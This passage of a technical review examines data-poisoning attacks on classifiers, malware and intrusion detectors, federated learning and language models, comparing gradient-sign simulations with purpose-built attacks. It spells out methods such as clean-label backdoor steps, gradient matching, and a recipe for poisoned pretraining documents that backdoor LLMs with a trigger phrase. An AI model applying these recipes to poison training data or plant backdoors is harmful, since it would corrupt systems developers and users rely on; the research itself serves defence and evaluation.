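| MixUp, which blends pairs of images | Liu and colleagues | 20.30% | 93.87% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | Liu and colleagues | 11.64% | 93.49% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a square | Zhu and colleagues | 11.30% | 95.53% |
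| JPEG compression, quality 90 | Liu and colleagues | 20.10% | 90.99% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | Liu and colleagues | 78.69% | 87.87% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | Liu and colleagues | 84.12% | 87.06% |
| Adversarial training | Zhu and colleagues | 82.70% | 85.10% |

Standard augmentation gave no protection, and cropping and flipping made the poison more effective than it was without augmentation. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on faint features, removed nearly all the damage. However, it lowers accuracy on clean data by more than nine percentage points and takes much more computation.

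Strong JPEG compression did about as well with far less computation. At quality 20 it brought the victim within three points of its clean-data score, but at quality 90 it made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns withstood compression far better, and the victim still scored only 54.04% at quality 20. A defence that removes PGD poison may therefore fail against a cruder attack that takes three seconds to generate, and a simulation that uses only gradient-sign perturbations would not reveal this.

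Most of these experiments also train the victim from random weights, but many people now build image classifiers by adapting a network pretrained on a large clean dataset. Such a network has already learned useful features before it is trained on any poison, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples. If the real system starts from pretrained weights, the simulated victim should too, because accuracy figures for victims trained from scratch may overstate the danger.

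## Setting the attacker's share of the data, labels and access

Every perturbed training set assumes an attacker who could change that share of the data, get it labeled as it is in the experiment, and take gradients from the model used to craft the perturbations. A researcher who picks these settings for convenience may simulate an attacker who doesn't exist. Each setting can also determine whether the perturbed data does any harm.

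### Altering a whole dataset

PGD perturbations ruined classifiers in experiments where the attacker altered every training image. An outsider would have to break into the victim's storage to do this. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* treats this as less realistic than adding new examples to data that the victim collects from the web or from users. An intruder who could overwrite everything would also have easier ways to cause damage, such as scrambling the labels.

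By contrast, a photographer who owns the data can perturb every picture before posting it, leave the captions correct and use any crafting model. The perturbed share is then 100% of the photographer's own pictures, but a company that scrapes them will normally mix them with pictures from elsewhere. In Fowl and colleagues' mixing experiment, adding perturbed images to clean ones had about the same effect as training on the clean ones alone. In that case, the photographer would stop the company from benefiting from the pictures but would not spoil its model.

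The company could suffer more if one owner supplies all the examples of a class, as may happen when a face-recognition system treats each person as a class. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed every training image of one class, the network recognised almost no clean images of that class.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that critics say this kind of protection gives users "a false sense of security". The photographer can't change copies already in circulation, but the company can wait for a training method that resists the perturbations.

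### Adding a small share

An outside attacker usually contributes a few examples to a collection that is otherwise clean. Papers on such attacks often count the poison as a percentage of the clean examples, which differs from the poison fraction. If the attacker adds a poison examples for every clean one, then

poison fraction = a / (1 + a)

Adding 3% gives a poison fraction of 2.9%, and adding 100% gives 50%. No amount of added poison brings the fraction to 100%.

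*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared three attacks designed for poisoning, with the attacker controlling different shares of the data. Gradient Canceling takes a bad set of weights as its target and searches for poison that makes training settle there. TGDA, which the same researchers published in 2022, estimates how the victim's weights will respond to changes in the poison. Gradient Matching adapts Geiping and colleagues' method for targeted poisoning. The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which was 94.95% without poison.

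| Attack | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient Matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |

With 3% poisoned data added, the strongest attack reduced the victim's accuracy to about 81%. That is serious damage for a working system, but far less than when Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the training data and accuracy fell to 6.25%. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that simple label flips at the same 3% share lowered the accuracy of the same type of network by only 0.16 points.

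Gradient Canceling gains little from more poison, partly because of its target weights. Those weights would have lowered the victim model's accuracy by 21.69 points, so even an attack that reached them exactly would not have lowered it further.

The Gradient Canceling figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with ordinary image files. In the main MNIST results, the poison's pixel values could fall outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the damage from 3% poison fell from 22.79 points to 11.28 for logistic regression, and from 9.55 to 5.87 for a convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 results appear to come from the unclipped version too.

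Dataset size also matters, even at a fixed poison fraction. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* found that, with 3% poison, two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used one of them to almost double a digit classifier's error on a small sample. On the full MNIST dataset, the same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 7.65% to 10.18% and reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. A simulation on a small subset can therefore overstate the harm to a model trained on the full dataset.

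### Why clean data limits the attacker

Lu and colleagues also worked out how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at a chosen set of weights, w. Training can settle there only if the clean and poisoned examples pull the weights in opposite directions with equal force:

g꜀ + a gₚ = 0

Here g꜀ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over the clean examples, gₚ is the same average over the poisoned examples, and a is again the number of poisoned examples per clean example.

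For logistic regression, this condition sets a minimum for a. Let t be the classifier's score for an example, counted as positive when it points to the correct class. Taking the dot product of each gradient with w turns the condition into one about single numbers, because each example then contributes

−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This quantity never falls below about −0.28, however extreme the example's features are. If the clean examples contribute c on average, the poison can cancel them only when

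a ≥ c / 0.28

If the attacker wants weights that misclassify every clean example with a score of t = −1, c is 0.73 and the attacker needs at least 2.6 poison examples for every clean one. For weights that misclassify every clean example by a narrow margin, with t = −0.1, c is only 0.053 and 19 poison examples per 100 clean ones could be enough. Accuracy is zero in both cases, but the second model is much less confident in its wrong answers.

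The minimum applies to poison of any kind, so an attacker who must also keep changes within 8/255 may need more. A similar condition holds for the last layer of a neural network, although meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single extreme example can have an arbitrarily large effect on the weights.

An attacker who alters the whole dataset has no gradient from clean examples to cancel, which helps explain why results for fully perturbed sets don't carry over to smaller shares. If a researcher perturbs 5% of a dataset with PGD and sees no loss of accuracy, the result shows only that PGD is a weak choice for an attacker with that share. Other attacks can do real damage with a smaller share, and they have improved since 2023, as Engstrom and colleagues' attack shows.

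### How the altered examples get their labels

A gradient-sign simulation usually keeps the original labels. That fits a victim whose labels come from people or from the data's owner, but some companies have too much data to label this way and use another classifier instead. An example that the attacker altered to fool one classifier may also fool the labelling classifier and so enter the training set with the wrong label.

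Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated this situation with Windows malware that automated tools had altered to evade detection. They added some of it to the training data of new detectors, varying its share of the data from 0.1% to 20% and the proportion of it mislabelled as harmless. For each of two datasets, they trained 99 detectors using gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one classifier. They then tested each detector on ordinary files and on altered malware held back from training.

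In the first dataset, which groups malware by family, a detector trained without any altered malware let 26.1% of the held-back samples through. When fully mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, the retrained detector let 92.8% through. The F1 score on ordinary files, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.9960 for both detectors. With 20% poison it was still 0.9913, so an operator who checked only ordinary files would be unlikely to notice the poisoning.

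Training on the altered malware improved the detector when Košťál and Jureček correctly labelled all of it as malicious. Apart from minor fluctuations, less of the held-back malware evaded detection than the original 26.1%. The same was true when a tenth of the labels were wrong, but when a fifth were wrong, evasion was well above that baseline at every share of altered malware they tried.

Košťál and Jureček describe the correctly labelled condition as essentially adversarial training, except that the samples are fixed. In both conditions, the detector can learn to recognise traces of the alterations, and the label determines whether it treats them as a sign of malicious or harmless software. Fully mislabelled samples therefore work much like a backdoor, with the alteration as the trigger.

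The jump to 92.8% depends partly on an easy dataset. It contains 17 malware families with many similar samples, and a detector trained on its unaltered files found only 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset. The second dataset is more varied, and 72.9% of its altered malware evaded the detector before any poisoning, which left less room for an increase. Labels mattered there too, because altered malware in the training data improved detection as long as no more than about a fifth of it was mislabelled. The held-back samples were altered with the same tools as the poison, so neither result shows whether mislabelling would help malware altered by other tools evade detection.

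None of those tools used FGSM, but an earlier study included it. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) poisoned a similar detector with altered malware or with harmless programs altered to look malicious, apparently keeping the true labels. They tested the poisoned detector only on ordinary files. The unpoisoned detector caught 62.44% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When FGSM samples made up 10% of the 2,000 training files, the poisoned detector caught 59.84% with altered malware and 60.49% with altered harmless programs.

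A loss of two or three points is weak evidence of harm here, because some of the other alteration methods slightly improved the detector, with results ranging from 59.58% to 63.84%. The FGSM gradients also came from a neural network that reads raw bytes, while the victim was a set of decision trees using different features. In a larger test that pooled all the methods, the choice of which files to alter made a clearer difference. At the same poison fraction and false-alarm rate, the detector caught 83.88% of malware after training with altered harmless programs and 86.07% after training with altered malware.

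Both malware studies found that modest amounts of such poison had little effect on the detection of ordinary malware. They may seem to disagree about how dangerous the poison is because the later study found severe damage when it tested detectors on altered malware, a test Kozák and Jureček didn't run on their retrained detectors.

To simulate a victim that labels its data automatically, a researcher can run the perturbed examples through a classifier and use its outputs as the training labels. Evasion success matters in this case because it determines how many labels are wrong. A control set with the same wrong labels on unperturbed examples would show how much of the damage comes from the labels alone.

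### Malicious clients in federated learning

Most poisoners have to guess at the victim's model by training a crafting model and hoping that the two are similar. Federated learning removes much of this guesswork. A server sends the current model to many clients, each client trains it on private data and returns new weights, and the server averages them. A malicious client can therefore compute gradients on the model it is attacking, and the server can't inspect the client's data.

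Clients can do damage without using that access. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients and had the malicious ones relabel all their dog images as cats. The model's recall for dogs (the share of dog images it recognised) fell by 7.9 percentage points when 10% of clients were malicious and by 25.4 points when 20% were. At 40%, recall fell to zero, but overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the dataset, so those clients had mislabelled about 4% of all the training images.

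*WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) lets malicious clients use the gradients. It trains small neural networks to classify network traffic from CIC-Darknet2020, which has four classes such as Tor and VPN traffic, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has eight kinds of attack traffic. It allows for up to a third of clients to be malicious, but in the experiments three of the 20 clients (15%) were. The clients held very uneven mixtures of classes.

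In each round, a malicious client takes its samples of a targeted class and alters some of them with FGSM, PGD or Gaussian noise. It replaces an original sample with the altered version only if the current global model misclassifies the altered version. The client then trains on the resulting data and sends its weights to the server. The researchers altered between 10% and 50% of the malicious clients' samples in the targeted class. If the data were divided evenly among all clients, 10% would be only 1.5% of that class overall.

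The table gives F1 scores out of 100 when the server averages all the models without any defence. The ranges show how the scores vary across the different amounts of altered data.

| Dataset and target | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020, one class | 89.8 | 74.2–77.0 | 75.2–75.4 | 74.9–75.3 |
| CIC-Darknet2020, three classes | 89.8 | 85.9–86.1 | 85.4–86.0 | 84.7–85.8 |
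| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, one class | 94.2 | 91.8 | 91.5–91.9 | 91.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, three classes | 94.2 | 91.7 | 91.5–92.3 | not reported |

The gradient methods did no more damage than noise, and on CIC-Darknet2020 noise did slightly more on average than either of them. The comparison isn't exact, because Sameera K. M. and colleagues set ε to 0.35 for FGSM and PGD but left the noise at its default size. The client also discarded any noisy sample that failed to fool the model, so the noise attack relied partly on access to the model. Still, these results don't suggest that the client needed gradients.

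Altering more than 10% of the targeted samples also made little difference. On CIC-Darknet2020, altering 10% with FGSM cut the class's recall from 76.1% to 3.6%, and raising the share to 50% lowered the F1 score by less than two more points. The drop in recall at 10% was far larger than Tolpegin and colleagues saw when a similar share of clients mislabelled an entire class.

The published pseudocode may explain this. In it, the malicious client trains on its other classes and then alters the targeted samples, but never trains on the altered samples, although the text describes that step. If the code followed the pseudocode, the malicious clients returned models that had not been trained on the targeted class in that round. All three methods would then do similar damage, however much data was altered. A control in which the malicious clients delete their targeted samples would test this explanation.

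Label flipping behaved more as one would expect, doing more damage when more labels were flipped. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report its results only for servers with a defence, so the fairest comparison with FGSM uses the same defence for both attacks. One such defence is Krum, which looks for the client model closest to the majority. On CIC-Darknet2020 with one targeted class, the F1 score under Krum was 88.9 when malicious clients flipped 10% of the labels and 76.3 when they flipped 50%. With FGSM, it was about 75.4 at both levels. The flipped class may not have been the one targeted with FGSM, so the gap at 10% doesn't prove that FGSM is the stronger attack.

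### How WeiDetect chooses clients

WeiDetect is a defence that runs on the server. The server keeps a private validation set and calculates each client model's F1 score on it. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for failure times, to the scores V:

F(V) = 1 − exp( −(V/λ)ᵝ )

Here λ and β are the scale and shape of the fitted curve, and F(V) is the share of scores that the curve predicts will be no higher than V. The server averages a fixed number of models with the highest values of F(V) and drops the rest. F(V) always rises with V, so the models with the highest F(V) also have the highest F1 scores. As described, the Weibull curve therefore doesn't affect which clients the server keeps, and the protection comes from validating the models on data that the attacker can't reach.

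With that validation, WeiDetect restored the targeted class's recall to 74.6% and the overall F1 score to 87.0 on CIC-Darknet2020 with 10% FGSM samples. The server also drops honest clients whose models perform badly, which may account for some of the improvement. Under a label-flipping attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect reached an F1 score of 95.9, higher than the 94.2 that ordinary averaging achieved with no attack. Running WeiDetect without malicious clients would show how much of the gain comes from dropping weak models.

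### Models that learn from live data

Some models keep learning after deployment, for example from user feedback or newly captured images. An attacker who can read the current weights and alter the incoming data needs to plan only one update ahead. Let gᵥ be the gradient of the loss on held-out clean data with respect to the weights, gₚ the gradient on the altered batch and η the learning rate. One update changes the loss on the clean data by about

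−η gᵥ · gₚ

The attacker therefore alters the batch until the two gradients point in opposite directions as far as possible.

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this on a ResNet-18 that had reached 83.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They altered the incoming images with PGD, but its signed steps followed an objective based on the next update instead of the loss on the images themselves. Altering a single batch of 100 images within 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 1.27 points.

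Pang and colleagues then had the attacker prepare the model by altering a series of earlier batches so that accuracy stayed roughly level while the model became more sensitive to a particular later batch. At 8/255, accuracy slipped to 81.31% during the preparation and then fell to 76.05% in one update. At ε = 0.1, it fell from 81.16% to 70.13%. Pang and colleagues also report larger drops, but for those they raised the momentum of the victim's optimiser, which an attacker who can only alter data doesn't control.

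The attacker's share is harder to define for live data. In a separate series of runs, altering every image in each batch led to a final drop of 12.03 points, and altering 10% of them led to a drop of 6.23. But these shares are per batch, and the attack can begin late in training. After 40 clean epochs, two epochs of fully altered batches make up less than 5% of all the training data to date but 100% of the recent data, so a simulation should report both shares.

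Pang and colleagues' best-known result, a fall from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, comes from their federated experiment. The attacker there altered the updates that clients send to the server, which is a form of model poisoning, so the result isn't evidence about perturbed data. All of these drops were also measured immediately after an update, and further clean data might repair the model. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a federated model could still reach good accuracy if the poisoning stopped early in training.

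### Where the simulation is most realistic

The table lists settings that would describe each of these attackers in a simulation.

| Attacker | Share to perturb | Labels to save | Model to take gradients from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner protecting published data | All of the owner's data, mixed with clean data from others | Original | One the owner trained |
| Outsider adding to a scraped dataset | A few per cent | Original, or those of a labelling classifier | One the outsider trained |
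| Malicious federated client | Part or all of the client's own data | Any the client chooses | The current global model |
| Contributor to a live model | Part of each recent batch | Original, or those the system assigns | The current model, if the attacker can read it |

Ordinary FGSM or PGD is most realistic when the attacker is the data owner, who can perturb every picture, has no reason to change the labels and doesn't need to know the victim's model. Clean data from other people is the main thing to add to the usual experiment.

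The federated client has the best gradients, but a client with full control of its device could do more damage by sending back harmful weights directly. Altering data makes sense for an attacker who can read the model and choose its training data but can't change the training software or its output, as Sameera K. M. and colleagues assume. Such an attacker could also look one update ahead, as Pang and colleagues did, so plain FGSM may understate the risk.

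The simulation is least realistic for an outsider who adds a few correctly labelled pictures to a large scraped dataset. Gradient-sign perturbations would probably do almost nothing in that case, while poison designed for the purpose lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5 to 14 points with 3% added. A developer who relied on the simulation would think the dataset was safer than it is.

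## Comparing the simulation with attacks designed for poisoning

Some attacks designed for poisoning also take signed gradient steps within a small perturbation budget. They differ from PGD in their objective, which depends on whether the attacker wants low accuracy, one particular mistake, a backdoor or a model that fails later.

### How much of the victim's training an attack models

FGSM and PGD use fixed weights, so they leave out the victim's training. Attacks designed for poisoning approximate the two-level problem by modeling part of that training. The back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and colleagues works through a training run in reverse, recovering the earlier weights as it goes, and calculates how each feature of the poison affected the result. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps, but it averages over 24 models that have trained for different lengths of time, so that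 the poison works both early and late in training. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew*, models only the direction of an update.

| Method | Part of the victim's training it models |
|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | None |
| Gradient matching | The direction of an update, at one set of trained weights |
| MetaPoison | Two training steps, averaged over 24 models |
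| Back-gradient optimisation | A training run, traced in reverse |

An attack that models more of the training can still be weaker. Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with MetaPoison at making a ResNet-18 misclassify a chosen CIFAR-10 image, with 1% of the training images altered by up to 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and MetaPoison in 42.5%. Each step of gradient matching takes so little computation that the attacker can repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

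### Perturbations that lower the loss

FGSM and PGD raise the crafting model's loss, so it is tempting to think that the high loss is what makes their output poisonous. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, lowered the loss instead and ruined image classifiers all the same. Their perturbation step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇x L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The update differs from an ordinary PGD step only in its minus sign, but the crafting model is different too. Huang, Ma and colleagues train this model for a few steps on the perturbed images, update the perturbations, and repeat until it makes almost no mistakes on the perturbed set. With a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 19.93% on clean images, compared with 94.77% after ordinary training.

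Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, may explain why this works. During training, each example pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that class. The push falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the model can already identify the class from an image's perturbation, that image therefore barely changes the weights, and the model learns little from what the picture shows. A new victim model has to learn to read the perturbations first, so this explanation is compatible with the idea that they act as shortcuts.

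Huang, Ma and colleagues also found that loss-raising perturbations from 20 steps of PGD didn't stop a network from learning. Even one-step FGSM did clear damage in Fowl and colleagues' experiment, so too few steps can't fully explain the failure. Differences in the crafting model or the step size may explain the rest.

If every image in a class gets the same perturbation, the gradient hardly matters. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that even when each class got a fixed pattern of random noise, a network stopped learning useful features after about 15 epochs. Stopping training early could still produce a good model with random noise, but not with loss-lowering noise. A simulation that uses one perturbation per class therefore needs a control with one random pattern per class.

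Clean data limits this attack much as it limits loss-raising perturbations. With 80% of the images altered, the victim still reached 86.85% accuracy. The perturbations do protect a class when all its images are altered. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested this on faces by altering every training photograph of 50 people in a dataset that also held unaltered photographs of 10,525 others. The resulting network recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a system that only had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person still worked well on the 50, because the network had learned to compare faces in general from the other people's photographs.

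Setting ART's `targeted` option and passing the true labels produces the same minus sign, but on a finished model, so the researcher has to add the alternating training to reproduce unlearnable examples. *Unlearnable Examples* also reports that adversarial training by the victim undoes much of the protection. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this by minimising the loss that remains after an adversarial perturbation. This gives the attacker a three-level optimisation problem and shows how closely a designed attack can be matched to the victim's training procedure.

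### Turning harmful gradients into training images

A malicious client in federated learning can send the server any update, including one that makes the model worse. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether an attacker who can supply only training examples could do as much harm.

Their attacker reads the current weights at every training step and uses a separate set of clean data to estimate the gradient of the next batch. The attacker computes a harmful gradient from this estimate, then searches for labelled images that would produce a similar gradient and adds them to the batch. The search method comes from privacy research, where an attacker uses it to reconstruct private images from their gradients. A matching image must exist in that setting because a real image produced the gradient, but there may be no image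 that produces the harmful gradient exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of weights in most networks, so the attacker usually has to settle for an approximation.

The most damaging version aims for the gradient

gₚ = g − zσ

where g is the average gradient on clean data, σ holds the standard deviation of each entry across clean examples, and z is a number the attacker chooses to do the most harm. When 1% of each batch was poison, training broke down in three of four runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Two simpler versions, which aimed to reverse the average gradient or turn it at a right angle, at most slowed training slightly at that share.

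That result depends on the training algorithm. The victim in those runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies each averaged gradient directly. With Adam, a common alternative that rescales the updates, none of the data attacks made the network useless. In one test with 10% poison, the network took 19 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best validation accuracy, and that accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.6%. Slower training can still be expensive for a victim with a large model.

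Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because the attacker must know the weights and add fresh poison at every step. The poison images also don't have to resemble real pictures, and the attack weakened as the researchers required a closer resemblance. The attack is a worst case, most relevant to models that learn from live data.

### Forcing one chosen mistake

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The simplest method would be to add that photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador", but a person checking the data could notice it. Gradient matching instead alters ordinary pictures of Labradors, keeping their correct labels, so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabeled otter would.

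Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss on the otter photograph labelled "Labrador", and gₚ for the summed gradient on the altered Labrador pictures. Both are gradients with respect to the network's weights. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

B is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. When B is 0, each training step that lowers the loss on the Labrador pictures also makes the network more likely to call the otter a Labrador. Geiping and colleagues match only the gradients' direction because their sizes vary greatly during training.

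Gradient matching minimises B by taking a cleanly trained model, keeping its weights fixed, and updating the poison images 250 times with a signed version of Adam, clipping the changes to the budget each time. The code looks a lot like PGD, but PGD uses the gradient of the loss on the poison images, while gradient matching uses the gradient of B, which also depends on the otter.

The method assumes that gradients which match at one set of weights will keep matching as the victim trains from a different starting point. Geiping and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 and found that, on average, the gradients of its poisoned training batches stayed aligned with the attacker's throughout training, while those of a clean model pointed the other way.

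The poison also has to work after the victim randomly crops and flips the training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 32.5% of trials when the attacker ignored these augmentations and in 91.25% when the attacker applied them while making the poison. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images by up to 8/255 was enough to succeed against a ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. An attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models the attacker couldn't inspect, was less reliable. With much larger changes of up to 32/255, the attacker's class was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

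An average accuracy score does not reveal this attack. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, less than the usual difference between two training runs on identical data. The chosen photograph may not even be in the test set. The attack also has to be tested on several targets, because some are much easier to attack than others. For each setting, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and poison, and trained eight new victim models on each.

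Ordinary FGSM and PGD don't represent targeted poisoning, because they compute perturbations without using the target. If a victim trained on PGD images still classifies the otter correctly, that doesn't show whether it would resist gradient matching.

### Planting a backdoor

A dataset perturbed with plain FGSM contains no trigger. Each image gets a pattern computed from its own gradient, so the attacker has no fixed pattern to add to other inputs later. If the patterns within a class are very similar, one of them might work as a trigger by accident. Adding it to clean images from other classes would test this.

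A backdoor attack can stamp a small pattern, such as a black-and-white square in the corner, on training images and relabel them as the attacker's chosen class. This leaves visibly wrong labels, so Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried stamping only images that already belonged to that class. This mostly failed, and even with the pattern on a quarter of the class's training images, the trigger worked more than half the time for only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the network can already recognise a bird without the square, training does little to make it associate the square with the label "bird".

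PGD helps by making the bird harder to recognise. The attack works in this order:

1. The attacker picks a class, such as "bird", and a few training images from it.
2. PGD perturbs those images to raise the loss of a separate, already trained model.
3. The attacker stamps the trigger on the perturbed images and leaves the label as "bird".
4. After the victim has trained, the attacker stamps the trigger on any picture that should be classified as a bird.

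With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the trigger worked more than half the time for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not appear to change except when Turner and colleagues altered every image in the class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and failed to recognise the class without it.

They limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 300 brightness levels. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this limit allows a change of about 5.4 levels per value, so the perturbations are comparable in size to those in the availability experiments.

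Two further tests support their explanation. Throughout training, the victim's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger. Small amounts of random noise also made the attack more effective, but large amounts weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise hides so much of the picture that the network needs only a weak link between the trigger and the class. A perturbation with strong features of the wrong class forces the network to learn a link that can override a clear picture.

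The best crafting model for a backdoor may be a poor choice for an availability attack. Turner and colleagues used adversarially trained models because their perturbations are more likely to resemble another class, but Fowl and colleagues found that poison crafted with such models was weak in availability attacks. The trigger's position also matters, since a pattern in one corner became almost useless when the victim augmented its images by cropping and flipping them. Copying the pattern into all four corners solved this, and the attack then worked better with augmentation than without it.

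Even clean-label backdoors can be made without PGD. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates a fixed trigger from a formula, with no crafting model, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks that limit the size of the perturbation. A simulation that always starts from PGD would miss such attacks.

In network traffic, the trigger can be an unusual value in a single column. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained a neural network on records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and used features such as the duration of a connection as triggers. They report effective backdoors with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, or one record in 100,000. The results for password-guessing attacks show how steeply success can rise around that point:

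| Share of training records poisoned | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% |
| 0.002% | 79% |
| 0.005% | 100% |

For these attacks, the trigger usually failed at the headline poisoning rate of 0.001% but succeeded every time at 0.005%. Timing features generally made better triggers than packet rates. In tests that poisoned two features together, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

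These success rates also need a cleanly trained model as a control. Spelter and colleagues found that suitable changes to several features they had not poisoned also fooled one poisoned detector about 80% of the time.

FGSM is a poor stand-in for this attack because it makes small changes to every column, and those changes differ from record to record. The backdoor depends on one or two columns taking a value that the attacker can reproduce later.

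### Harm that appears only under later attack

Some poison is meant to leave accuracy on clean data intact and make the model easier to fool after deployment. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, do this by increasing the curvature of the victim's loss around each image. For a small change h to an image x, the loss is approximately

L(x + h) ≈ L(x) + g · h + ½ hᵀHh

where g is the gradient with respect to the image and H is the Hessian, which here holds second derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. If L(x) is low but H is large, the model does well on the original image and badly on a slightly altered one. The attacker alternates between training a crafting model on clean and perturbed images and updating the perturbations to keep the loss low while making H larger. Calculating H in full took about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues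 estimate its size from its effect in a single direction, which takes about 0.008 seconds.

The perturbations were limited to 3/255. On TinyImageNet, a poisoned ResNet-18 had the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one, 72%, but the smallest FGSM change that fooled it was about a third smaller. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned VGG16's accuracy under an FGSM attack was 14%, compared with 65% for the clean model. Gaussian noise also harmed the poisoned model more, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 45%, compared with a drop from 89% to 80% for the clean model.

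The attack also isn't always hidden in those CIFAR-10 results. A fall in clean accuracy from 89% to 75% would alert any developer who knew what accuracy to expect. The attacker also has to poison a large share of the data. With 20% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy was 88% but the model was no easier to fool with FGSM or PGD. Clear harm appeared at 40%, when clean accuracy was 87%.

FGSM belongs in this experiment as the evasion attack in the final test. PGD poison can have a similar side effect, as Liu and colleagues found, but it isn't designed to preserve clean accuracy, so it represents only part of deferred poisoning.

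### Poisoning text

A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, so a program can take an FGSM step on them, but the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token.

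Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and the nearest other word, "fine", has (0.5, 0.6). A signed step of 0.05 might move "good" to (0.75, 0.35). No text produces that point, and rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, which removes the perturbation. A step large enough to reach "fine" replaces the whole word, and a reader can see the change. The same problem occurs in real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

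An attacker can still use gradients to choose which words to substitute. Bouaziz and colleagues cite work that extends gradient matching to language models. But the attacker must choose among whole tokens, so a budget such as 8/255 does not apply.

An attacker can poison a language model without computing gradients. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes what was then the largest test of poisoning during pretraining. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, added the trigger, and followed it with 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

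The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every configuration three times. To score the backdoor, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output.

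The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but didn't require more poisoned documents.

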